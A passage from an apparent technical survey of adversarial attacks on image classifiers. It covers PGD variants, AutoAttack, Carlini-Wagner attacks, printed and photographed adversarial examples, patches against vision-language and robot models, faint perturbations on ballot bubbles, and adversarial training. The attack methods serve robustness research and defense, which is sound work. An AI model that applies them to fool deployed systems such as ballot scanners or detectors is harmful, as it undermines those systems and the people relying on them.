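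Dong's team set α = ε/T for T steps, so the changes can never add up to more than ε. This makes clipping unnecessary, but the budget is still a fixed limit, so the method belongs to the family. The small step size is a disadvantage when a slope changes sign. In the two-pixel example, the attack takes four steps of 0.25 and stops at (1, −0.5) with a loss of 1.45.

Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts the step size during the run, so the user only has to choose the number of steps. Croce and Hein start with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and check progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and then at shorter intervals. They halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best value has not improved since. After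 each halving, the run continues from the best picture found so far. A momentum term smooths the path, and a second projection keeps the momentum from carrying the picture out of the box.

The objective can also vary. A classifier computes one score zᵢ per class, then converts the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss depends on those probabilities. When the network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the slopes become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Taking the sign doesn't help, because the sign of zero is zero. On one published CIFAR-10 defense, Croce and Hein found that almost all slopes were rounded to zero and PGD was ineffective. PGD worked much better after they divided all the scores by a positive constant, which never changes the predicted label.

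Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the probabilities and compares the scores directly:

(highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Croce and Hein also proposed a third loss, which divides this difference by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. They ran APGD with each loss on 43 networks trained to resist attack. The networks still classified 54.0 percent of the pictures correctly when APGD used the usual loss, 49.5 percent when it used Carlini and Wagner's and 48.5 percent when it used the third. Against the best version of PGD with a fixed step size, accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.9 points higher. In this comparison, the choice of loss mattered more than how the step size was controlled.

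Croce and Hein combined two forms of APGD with two other kinds of attack in a test called AutoAttack. One is a black-box attack. The other, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and is described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defenses, all but two were weaker than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

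An objective can also be an average. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examines defenses that pick one of several classifiers at random for each picture. The standard attack on such a defense, adaptive PGD, averages the loss over the classifiers, so the gradient of this average loss is the average of their gradients. Adaptive PGD is also abbreviated APGD but is unrelated to Auto-PGD. Dong's team combined several known networks to try to fool an unknown one, and averaging the networks' scores worked better than averaging their losses or probabilities. The denoising loss of a diffusion model is also an average.

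The third part is the set of allowed images. For attacks on CIFAR-10, the paper on randomized ensembles uses an L2 budget of 128/255 with steps of 32/255, and an L∞ budget of 8/255 with steps of 2/255. Although the L2 budget is the larger number, spreading it evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 2.3/255.

### A price instead of a limit

Carlini and Wagner's best-known attack has no budget. It searches for a δ that minimizes

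‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is positive until the target class has the highest score and zero from then on. The first term puts a price on the perturbation, as in the ostrich search of Szegedy's team, and Carlini and Wagner also repeat the optimization for different values of c. They look for the smallest c that works, because a larger one leads to a larger change than necessary. Their L∞ attack, which also uses a penalty, ran about ten times slower than the iterative sign method.

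To keep the pixels valid without clipping, they write each one (on a scale from 0 to 1) as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ · (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimize over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel.

This attack takes gradient steps on an objective but never projects onto a budget, so it is outside the family. Carlini and Wagner also tested a version that clips the pixels to the valid range after each step. This clipping is a projection onto the set of all valid images, while the objective penalizes the perturbation. The definition therefore has to mention the budget, because a definition that required only some projection would include this version.

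Other attacks are harder to classify. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes an L∞ attack named after Carlini and Wagner that has a fixed budget but no projection. It rescales the tanh formula so that each pixel always stays within ε of its original value. Decoupling direction and norm (DDN), which Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues describe, projects in every round onto a sphere whose radius shrinks when the current picture fools the network and grows when it doesn't. Its individual steps resemble PGD's, but the search determines the size of the perturbation, as in Carlini and Wagner's original attack.

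Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues distinguish two aims. An attacker can fix the size of the change and seek the greatest effect, or fix the effect and seek the smallest change. The first suits a photographer who has decided how much alteration is acceptable. The second needs a clear test of success, which a classifier's label provides but an edited photograph usually doesn't. A penalty on visible change also works with measures of visibility that have no simple projection. Glaze, a tool for protecting artists' styles, uses a penalty of this kind.

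Penalizing the L∞ norm directly works badly because the norm depends only on the value that has changed the most. If one value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, gradient descent reduces the first change and lets the second grow, then does the reverse. When Carlini and Wagner tried this, the search kept alternating between two poor solutions, so they replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold that they gradually lowered. Clipping avoids the problem because it limits the change to each value separately.

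### Steps, restarts and rounding

PGD's settings can change its result even when the objective and the budget stay the same. The steps must be able to cover the distance from one edge of a pixel value's allowed interval to the other, because a random start may make the full crossing necessary. When ε = 8/255, that distance is 16 levels on the 0–255 scale. Mądry's team trained with seven steps of size 2, which cover at most 14 levels. Their stronger test used 20 steps of the same size, which cover up to 40.

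Steps that are too large can make values jump back and forth over the best point, and steps that are too small can also weaken the attack. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports testing step sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.01 gave the strongest attack on one set of networks. On the paper's own network, 0.01 was also stronger than 0.007. A smaller budget usually requires smaller steps, so the search has to be repeated for each ε.

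With a fixed step size, the loss soon levels off, so extra steps add little. Croce and Hein therefore warn against judging an attack by its number of steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an increase to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack only from 57.4 to 57.2 percent. Marius Mosbach, an outside tester, then combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and reduced the accuracy to 52.9 percent, though on a subset of 1,000 pictures.

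Mądry and colleagues varied both settings on their resistant network for handwritten digits:

| Steps per run | Accuracy with 1 start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The restarts strengthened the attack more than the extra steps did, but 20 runs of 40 steps also took eight times as much computation as one run of 100. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that at least ten random starting points have been effective, and recommends that researchers report every setting. The settings have changed little since. *MemLoss* (2025) tests its networks with 40 steps of 0.01 and five restarts at ε = 8/255, and finds that more steps or restarts lower the accuracy only slightly.

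The last effect comes from saving the picture, because PGD computes fractional pixel values and an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest whole number erases a change of 0.4 and turns a change of 0.6 into a change of 1. Cutting off the decimals is worse, because a rise from 120 to 120.9 disappears while a fall to 119.9 becomes 119. Of the 35 attack and verification methods that *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examines, only BIM searches among whole-number images from the start, because its steps are exactly 1.

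Rounding hardly matters for large changes. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 steps. It matters much more for attacks that look for minimal changes. Their own L∞ attack could give an ImageNet picture any label by altering only the lowest bit of each value, so an error of half a step is half of the change. They repaired rounded pictures by adjusting one value at a time until the attack worked again. *DMS* (2024) instead uses the gradient to decide whether each value should go up or down. At the budgets of 8 or 16 steps that are common in image protection, rounding alone is unlikely to undo much of the protection.

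### Any loss with usable slopes

In Croce and Hein's formula, f can be any function that turns a picture into a number, and S can be any set onto which a program can project. The formula contains no label and no classifier. Mądry's team could therefore replace the usual loss with Carlini and Wagner's and leave the rest of PGD as it was. The same steps work with a generator. If E is the encoder of a latent diffusion model, a protector can choose

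f(x + δ) = ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖²

and PGD will look for a perturbation within the budget that moves the latent as far as possible from its original position. The denoising loss can take the same place.

The loop needs only slopes that the computer can calculate and that do not vanish. This f is at its minimum at δ = 0, so its slope there is zero and a random start is necessary. PGD only raises the value of the chosen function. A high enough loss on the correct label guarantees a wrong answer from a classifier, but a displaced latent or a large denoising loss does not guarantee a spoiled picture, so experiments have to establish that link for each generator and each kind of use.

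## Adversarial examples seen through a camera

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can send the classifier exact pixel values. But a robot, surveillance system or phone app takes its own pictures, so an attacker can only change what is in front of the lens. In 2016 it was an open question whether a perturbation that changed pixel values by a few steps out of 255 would still fool a classifier after being photographed. In the paper that introduced BIM, Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing adversarial images on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone.

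### Print, photograph, crop

The team computed perturbations against Inception v3 with FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class method, at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. They placed several pairs of original and altered images on each page, put QR codes in the corners, and printed the pages at 600 dots per inch. They photographed each page in normal indoor light with a handheld Nexus 5x phone pointed roughly straight at the paper. They deliberately left the angle, distance and lighting uncontrolled, since small variations might destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values, but they didn't look for difficult angles.

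A program found the four QR codes, used their positions to undo the perspective, and cropped each picture to a square of its original size. If it missed a code, the team discarded the whole photo, which usually removed 3 to 6 percent of the images and never more than 10 percent. The classifier therefore always received a well-aligned picture of the right size, which made the attack easier than it would be against a camera passing a poster in the street.

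For each of the twelve combinations of method and budget, the team used two sets of 102 images. They chose the first set at random. For the second, prefiltered set, they accepted only images that the classifier got right in the original and wrong in the altered version before printing, with at least 80 percent confidence in its top prediction. This set represents an attacker who has the model and is free to choose a picture after checking that it fools the model as a file.

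### The destruction rate

A camera also causes mistakes on unaltered pictures, so accuracy on the photographs doesn't show how many adversarial images stopped working. The team defined a separate measure for this, the destruction rate. For image k, let cₖ be 1 if the classifier gets the original right and 0 otherwise. Let aₖ be the same for the altered image, and tₖ for the altered image after a transformation such as printing and photographing. Then

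d = Σ cₖ(1 − aₖ)tₖ / Σ cₖ(1 − aₖ)

The denominator is the number of images that were classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The numerator is the number of those images that were classified correctly again after the transformation.

In the prefiltered set, cₖ = 1 and aₖ = 0 for every image. The factor cₖ(1 − aₖ) is then always 1, and the formula becomes

d = (1/n) Σ tₖ

which is simply the classifier's accuracy on the photographed adversarial images. For FGSM at ε = 16, both numbers are 5.1 percent.

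In the random set, the change in accuracy and the destruction rate can differ widely. At ε = 16, the classifier got 36.3 percent of the FGSM images right as files and 36.4 percent as photographs, yet the destruction rate was 12.5 percent. Out of every 100 images, the attack had succeeded on about 49, and the classifier labeled about 6 of those correctly as photographs. Accuracy stayed about the same because the classifier got roughly as many other images right as files but wrong as photographs.

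These are the results of Kurakin and colleagues at ε = 16, with accuracy measured on the classifier's first guess:

| Method | Accuracy on photographed originals | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographed altered images | Destruction rate, random set | Destruction rate, prefiltered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
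| Least-likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

(The accuracy columns come from the random sets.)

The ranking of the three methods reverses when the images are printed and photographed. The least-likely-class method fooled the classifier almost every time when given the image files, but in the photographs it lowered accuracy by only 11 percentage points compared with the originals, while FGSM lowered it by 43. Each row has its own sample of about a hundred images, so a difference of a few points means little, but these gaps are much larger. Attacks with smaller perturbations were less effective. At ε = 2, the destruction rate of FGSM in the random set was 61.1 percent, and the classifier labeled 54.5 percent of the photographed FGSM images correctly, against 65.7 percent of the originals.

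Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that iterative methods find subtle patterns in which the changes to many pixels depend on each other, and that printing and photographing disrupt these patterns. The results for the prefiltered sets support this. Images that fool the classifier confidently should survive better than average, and with FGSM they did, but with both iterative methods they survived worse. The team suggests that the iterative methods reach very high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera loses.

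The size of the perturbations may explain some of the difference. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε, while the iterative methods can leave values short of the limit, so their perturbations may be smaller in the L2 norm at the same ε. The team did not test the two explanations separately.

### Which distortions do the damage

To find out which part of the process was harmful, the team applied simple distortions by computer to 1,000 images with ε = 16. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5 percent of the adversarial images made with FGSM and BIM, and less than 20 percent of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80 or 90 percent for the iterative methods. No distortion destroyed all the images, and those made with FGSM again survived most often.

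An example with two neighboring pixels shows why this is plausible. Suppose the perturbation raises one by 16 and lowers the other by 16. A brightness change adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't change the perturbation. A 10 percent increase in contrast turns the changes into +17.6 and −17.6. But a blur that averages the two pixels cancels the perturbation. JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, so it also tends to remove patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel.

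In the photograph experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. As a black-box demonstration, the team showed printed images to the TensorFlow Camera Demo, a phone app that used a different model. The app recognized a printed photograph of a washing machine but mislabeled altered prints of the same photograph. The team repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking contest, but did not measure how often the attack works.

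### Optimizing for many views at once

The 2016 team had done nothing to prepare their images for the camera, and they expected attacks that did so to succeed more often. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such an attack and called it expectation over transformation (EOT). Where an ordinary attack optimizes the picture as it is, EOT optimizes the average result over many random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of light. It searches for the altered picture x′ that maximizes

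average over t of [log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

The first term increases with the probability of the target label after the transformation. The second is a penalty for visible change, weighted by λ. It measures the distance between the two pictures after the transformation, as a viewer would see them, in LAB, a color space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people.

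At each step, the program applies new random transformations to the current picture, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels through each one, and changes the picture along the average of these gradients. As with the denoising loss, this average is only an estimate of the true gradient.

Athalye and colleagues call their optimizer projected gradient descent, but its only projection clips values to the valid pixel range, and it uses a penalty instead of a budget. It is therefore outside the PGD family, like the clipped version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The averaging doesn't require a penalty, so an attacker could instead average the objective and clip every value to a fixed L∞ budget.

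The team first tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a random target label for each. The transformations included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label to 96.4 percent of 1,000 random views of each altered picture. It correctly labeled 70.0 percent of the views of the originals but only 0.9 percent of those of the altered pictures. All these views were computer-generated, not photographed, so the 96.4 percent isn't directly comparable with the 2016 results.

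For solid objects, the team optimized the texture, the color pattern that covers the surface. When the object's pose is fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so slopes are easy to compute through the rendering. The team computed 200 textures, one for each of 20 target labels on each of ten digital models, and the average success rate in simulation was 83.4 percent.

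They then printed a turtle and a baseball in color. The printer's colors varied between prints, so they included random color errors among the transformations. They took 100 photos of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier labeled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photos, gave it some other wrong label in 16, and recognized a turtle in 2. It labeled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photos and recognized it in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. The classifier always labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly. The results show that one fixed pattern can fool a classifier from most sides, but two objects are not enough to estimate how often the method works.

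### Why more transformations need a larger perturbation

Suppose a picture has two pixel values, and the attacker has to raise the target label's score by 2. From the front, the score has a slope of 1 for both values, so a budget of 1 is enough to succeed by raising each value by 1. From the side, the slopes are 1 and −1, and the same perturbation has no effect because its two contributions cancel. Changing the second value raises the score in one view and lowers it by the same amount in the other. To succeed in both views, the attacker therefore has to raise the first value by 2, which takes twice the budget needed for the front view alone.

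The same holds for a full picture. In the straight-line approximation, the largest average gain within an L∞ budget of ε is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the averaged slopes. Slopes with opposite signs cancel in the average, so this sum is never larger than the average of the sums computed for each view separately. When the views agree less, a larger ε is needed to reach the same average gain.

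Athalye and colleagues observed in practice that a perturbation that has to withstand only rotations of up to 30 degrees can be smaller than one that must also withstand shifts and changes of size. The average LAB distance per pixel was about a hundred times as large for the 200 textured objects as for the 1,000 flat pictures, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. If the set of transformations is too wide, no perturbation works. They give the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

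EOT also gives no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen set. For the turtle, a rough approximation of lighting and printing was good enough, and the classifier labelled it a rifle under very different lights. Someone protecting a photograph can't include every kind of processing, because each one added to the average uses up part of the small perturbation allowed.

### Eyeglasses, road signs and patches

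Many physical attacks avoid the small budget by changing only a small part of the scene, but changing it a lot. Mahmood Sharif's group printed colorful eyeglass frames in 2016 that made a face-recognition system take the wearer for someone else. The frames cover about 6 percent of the picture, according to Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. The group optimized one pattern over a set of portraits and added a penalty for colors that a printer can't reproduce. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, write a version of this non-printability score as

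average over the patch's pixels p of min (p − c)²

where the minimum runs over all printable colors c. A second common penalty adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, which favors smooth areas over the fine patterns that a camera loses.

A group including Ivan Evtimov and Kevin Eykholt altered road signs using a perturbation optimized over photographs of real signs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey, reports a success rate of more than 80 percent for this method in field tests. Tom Brown's group used expectation over transformation (EOT) to make the adversarial patch, a printed image that pushes a classifier toward a chosen label in almost any scene. All these changes are easy to see. This may not matter on a wall or a T-shirt, but people who post portraits usually want them to look unaltered.

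More recent work tests patches on newer models, often without a camera. Liang and colleagues placed patches on people in images and tested them against eleven systems that locate objects, including small vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt. They counted only images in which the system still found the person when a plain gray patch of the same size was used, to exclude failures caused merely by covering part of the person. Failure rates ranged from 9.2 to 78.3 percent. They added all the patches by computer, and "physical" in their title refers to the kind of attacker they had in mind.

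*TRAP* (2026) reports a test with a real robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. A printed patch on the table disrupted at least one step of the model's reasoning in 13 of 15 trials. When objects on the patch partly covered it, a patch optimized with PGD succeeded in 19 of 50 trials. The two rates may measure success differently.

A third project from 2026 had an inconclusive physical test. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed stickers for vehicle roofs to hide the vehicles from aerial cameras. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colors to learn what their printer could produce, and restricted the optimization to those colors. In simulation, the stickers had a success rate of 12.1 percent. The physical test detected no effect, but it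 was too weak to rule out any rate below 13.3 percent, so its result is consistent with the simulation.

### Putting the printer into the loop

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) returned to small changes spread over the whole picture. They followed the 2016 procedure with a color laser printer, a hand-held iPhone 13 Pro and markers for automatic cropping. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier with FGSM and with PGD, which ran for 12 steps of size 1.

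An exact model of a printer and a camera is hard to write down, and without one there are no slopes to compute. The team got around this by using the real devices in the optimization. Write photo(x + δ) for the cropped photograph of the printed picture. This photograph equals

x + δ + C, where C = photo(x + δ) − (x + δ)

The program feeds the photograph to the classifier and computes the slopes there, treating C as a constant. It then applies these slopes to the digital picture as if the printer and camera had not been in between. This is called a straight-through estimator. It suits FGSM and PGD because they use only the signs of the slopes. Brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens it in the photograph too, so the slope usually has the right sign even if its size is wrong. Bad cropping, which the team saw in some cases, misaligns the pixels in the photograph with those in the file.

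The method needs a new sheet of paper for every step. The whole experiment took 113 printouts, each with the same six pictures. ResNet-50 recognized five of the six originals, both as files and in photographs. Xu and colleagues report how many of the six it still got right in photographs of the altered versions:

| Budget | FGSM, computed on files | FGSM, with the printer in the loop | PGD, computed on files | PGD, with the printer in the loop |
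|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The table shows that printing weakened the ordinary attacks, although the paper describes it as destroying them. The classifier got every PGD image wrong when given the files, but got two or three of six right when given photographs of the prints. The 2016 results are similar where the conditions match. Inception v3 got 51.0 percent of the photographed BIM images right at ε = 8, and 36.4 percent of the photographed FGSM images right at ε = 16.

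With the printer in the loop, PGD left no correct answers at a budget of only 4/255. A small perturbation can therefore survive printing if the attacker optimizes it for that process. The evidence is thin because Xu's team tested only six images, compared with about a hundred per condition in the 2016 study. They also photographed each printout only once, so they didn't check whether the same print works from another angle or with another phone. The perturbations were less effective without printing. At budgets of 4/255 and above, ResNet-50 classified two or three of the six altered images correctly when it received them as files. This method fits the perturbation to one real printer and camera, whereas EOT optimizes it over many simulated conditions.

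The same team also combined the method with a driving simulator, without printing anything. They altered a painting on a rectangular surface in street scenes. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the average precision of a detector for vehicles and pedestrians fell from 43.3 to 4.2 percent.

### Printed ballots

The largest recent tests of small printed perturbations concern voting. Many US ballots have a small bubble beside each name, and a machine decides whether the voter has filled it. An attacker who controls the print shop could add faint noise to an empty bubble so that the machine counts a vote. Mahmood and colleagues printed such bubbles on a laser printer and scanned them. The printer simulates gray with patterns of black dots, which damages both faint perturbations and ordinary pictures. Accuracy on unaltered bubbles fell from over 99 percent to under 90, so the team placed a denoising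 network in front of the classifiers. With the denoiser in place, some classifiers still made mistakes on the altered bubbles at a budget of 16/255.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, extended the experiment to 144,000 printed and scanned adversarial examples. They compared attacks under several norms, each at a strength that most members of a panel of six election-security experts judged imperceptible on paper. These are the accuracies on altered bubbles for the L∞ attack at 16/255 and for an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all changes:

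| Classifier | L∞, as files | L∞, printed | L1, as files | L1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT, a vision transformer | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so an accuracy of 50 percent often means that the classifier mistook every blank bubble for a filled one.

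The L∞ attack always succeeded against VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on digital files but had no effect on either after printing, a destruction rate of 100 percent. Against CaiT, with the same printer, scanner and budget, the rate was about 8 percent, assuming no other bubbles changed classification. The destruction rate therefore depends on the classifier and its perturbation as well as on the distortion. The denoising network may have removed part of the perturbations, so printing alone might destroy fewer adversarial examples. The images are tiny, at 40 by 50 gray pixels, and a flatbed-like scan distorts them less than a hand-held camera would, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to results with photographs.

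When the images were printed, the L1 attack was the strongest against three of the four classifiers. To find out why, Kamal and colleagues measured how accurately the printer had reproduced each perturbation, but accuracy did not predict success. An attack that could change only one pixel had the smallest average printing error, yet it fooled none of the four classifiers.

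## Adversarial training: using the attack to harden the model

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples computed against its current weights. Goodfellow's team did this with FGSM in 2014. Mądry and colleagues first defined precisely the problem that such training should solve, then replaced FGSM's single step with PGD.

### Two nested problems

Write θ for the network's weights. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Mądry's team let an attacker change every picture first:

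minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the untargeted attack, with the weights fixed. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that it uses the altered version of each picture that gives the highest loss. Problems of this min-max form are much older than neural networks, and the team traces them back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

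A loss below 0.69, the negative logarithm of one half, means that the correct label has more than half of the probability. If the inner maximum for a picture is below 0.69, this guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. The true maximum is hard to find because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks.

In one training step for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the program takes a small batch of pictures and adds a random number between −8 and 8 to every color value. It then runs seven PGD steps of size 2 while the weights stay fixed. Using the resulting pictures, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Then it discards the perturbations, because they were computed for the old weights. The next time a picture comes up, PGD begins from a new random point, so the team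 saw no benefit in several restarts within one training step. Each update needs seven pixel gradients in addition to the usual weight gradient.

### Why the worst picture can stand in for the maximum

The program computes the weight slopes as if δ were a constant. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it can shift when they change. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which this shift doesn't matter. If δ* is the only worst perturbation, then

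slope of the maximum loss = slope of loss(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed

Suppose a model has one weight θ, one pixel change δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ − δ²/2. For θ between −1 and 1, the worst change is δ = θ, which gives a loss of θ²/2 with a slope of θ. At θ = 0.5, that slope is 0.5. If δ stays fixed at 0.5, the loss is 0.5θ − 0.125, and its slope is also 0.5. The slopes agree because the loss is flat in δ at its peak, so a small shift in δ hardly changes the loss.

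The example also shows how a bad attack can stop training. At δ = 0, the loss is zero for every θ, so its slope is zero and θ no longer changes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also warns that a point which doesn't solve the inner problem can yield a zero direction.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units have kinks where the slope jumps, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD also finds only local peaks, so they apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local peak is the highest point. This supports only the weaker claim that the update makes progress against that part of the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact solution, and relies on the training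 working in practice.

Ties between perturbations cause a deeper problem. Mądry's team had claimed that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the loss can rise at every learning rate. A simple case with two weights and two perturbations shows how this can happen. Let the losses be

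a: 1 + θ₁

b: 1 − 2θ₁ + θ₂

At θ = (0, 0), the losses at a and b both equal 1. The gradient at a is (1, 0), so a step of 0.1 against it leads to (−0.1, 0). The loss at a falls to 0.9, but the loss at b rises to 1.2, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.2. A smaller step doesn't help, because the loss at b still rises by twice the size of the step. A step to (−0.1, −0.3) would have lowered both losses to 0.9, but it can't be found from the gradient at a alone. The original proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. When there are ties, a step in the opposite direction may not lower it.

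Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a better direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method uses a finite set of adversarial examples for a picture instead of a single one. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training, but PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization, a common rescaling of the values inside a network. The team says that current theory can't explain this. Convergence proofs exist for simpler cases. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove convergence for two-layer networks, but they assume that a linear function can separate the classes, and they change the loss that the attack maximizes.

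### One hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point by running it from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each run continued until the loss leveled off. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

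The runs ended at different peaks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees, so the perturbations had little in common. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The inner problem therefore seems to have many solutions that are about equally good, and PGD finds one almost every time.

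The same finding makes the counterexample more relevant, because many distant perturbations with nearly the same loss are close to a tie, and an update against one may strengthen another. Fresh random starts probably help, since later updates will tend to train against the other perturbations.

### The first-order adversary

A first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss but no information about its curvature. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. Because nearly all optimization in machine learning is first-order, they argued that a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack then in use. In this sense they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

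The restarts support this conjecture only indirectly, because they compare runs of PGD with each other. A different first-order method might reach peaks that PGD misses from every starting point, and the team acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. The guarantee of the min-max problem also doesn't carry over to the trained network, because it requires an upper bound on the maximum loss and PGD gives only a lower bound. If PGD reaches a loss of 0.5, the true maximum is at least 0.5 but could be higher.

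Such an upper bound requires a verifier, a program that proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the share of pictures with such a proof the certified accuracy. This can never be higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combined test, but the two can be close. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a five-layer network with a proven accuracy of 32.24 percent and 32.64 percent under AutoAttack. In exchange, the network loses much of its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, classifying only 44.73 percent of them correctly.

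Even the perturbation that exactly maximizes the loss isn't always the most harmful one. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels with 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, but the model still answers correctly. Another perturbation gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, so the loss is only 0.71, but the model answers incorrectly. An attack that maximizes the loss would select the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) proposes this use of a loss as a substitute for classification error as an explanation for why adversarial training has not produced enough robustness.

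### The experiments of 2017

On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network got 98.8 percent of the unaltered pictures right and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack in the team's tests. FGSM alone had reduced an ordinary network from 99.2 to 6.4 percent. CIFAR-10 was harder. Mądry and colleagues report these accuracies for three copies of one wide network at ε = 8/255:

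| Training | Unaltered pictures | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 3.5 to 45.8 percent and cost about 8 points on ordinary pictures.

The size of the network also mattered. The smallest digit network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, learned to classify digits in ordinary training. When the team trained it on PGD images, it assigned the same digit to every picture. A robust classifier must keep its boundary away from a whole box around each picture, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating the pictures alone.

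The team also found that the robust digit network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer did little more than set dark pixels to zero, which removes small perturbations there. Setting dark pixels to zero works for digits, which are nearly black and white, but it would destroy much of a photograph, so the digit result is weak evidence about photographs. When the team built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

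### Defenses that hide the gradient

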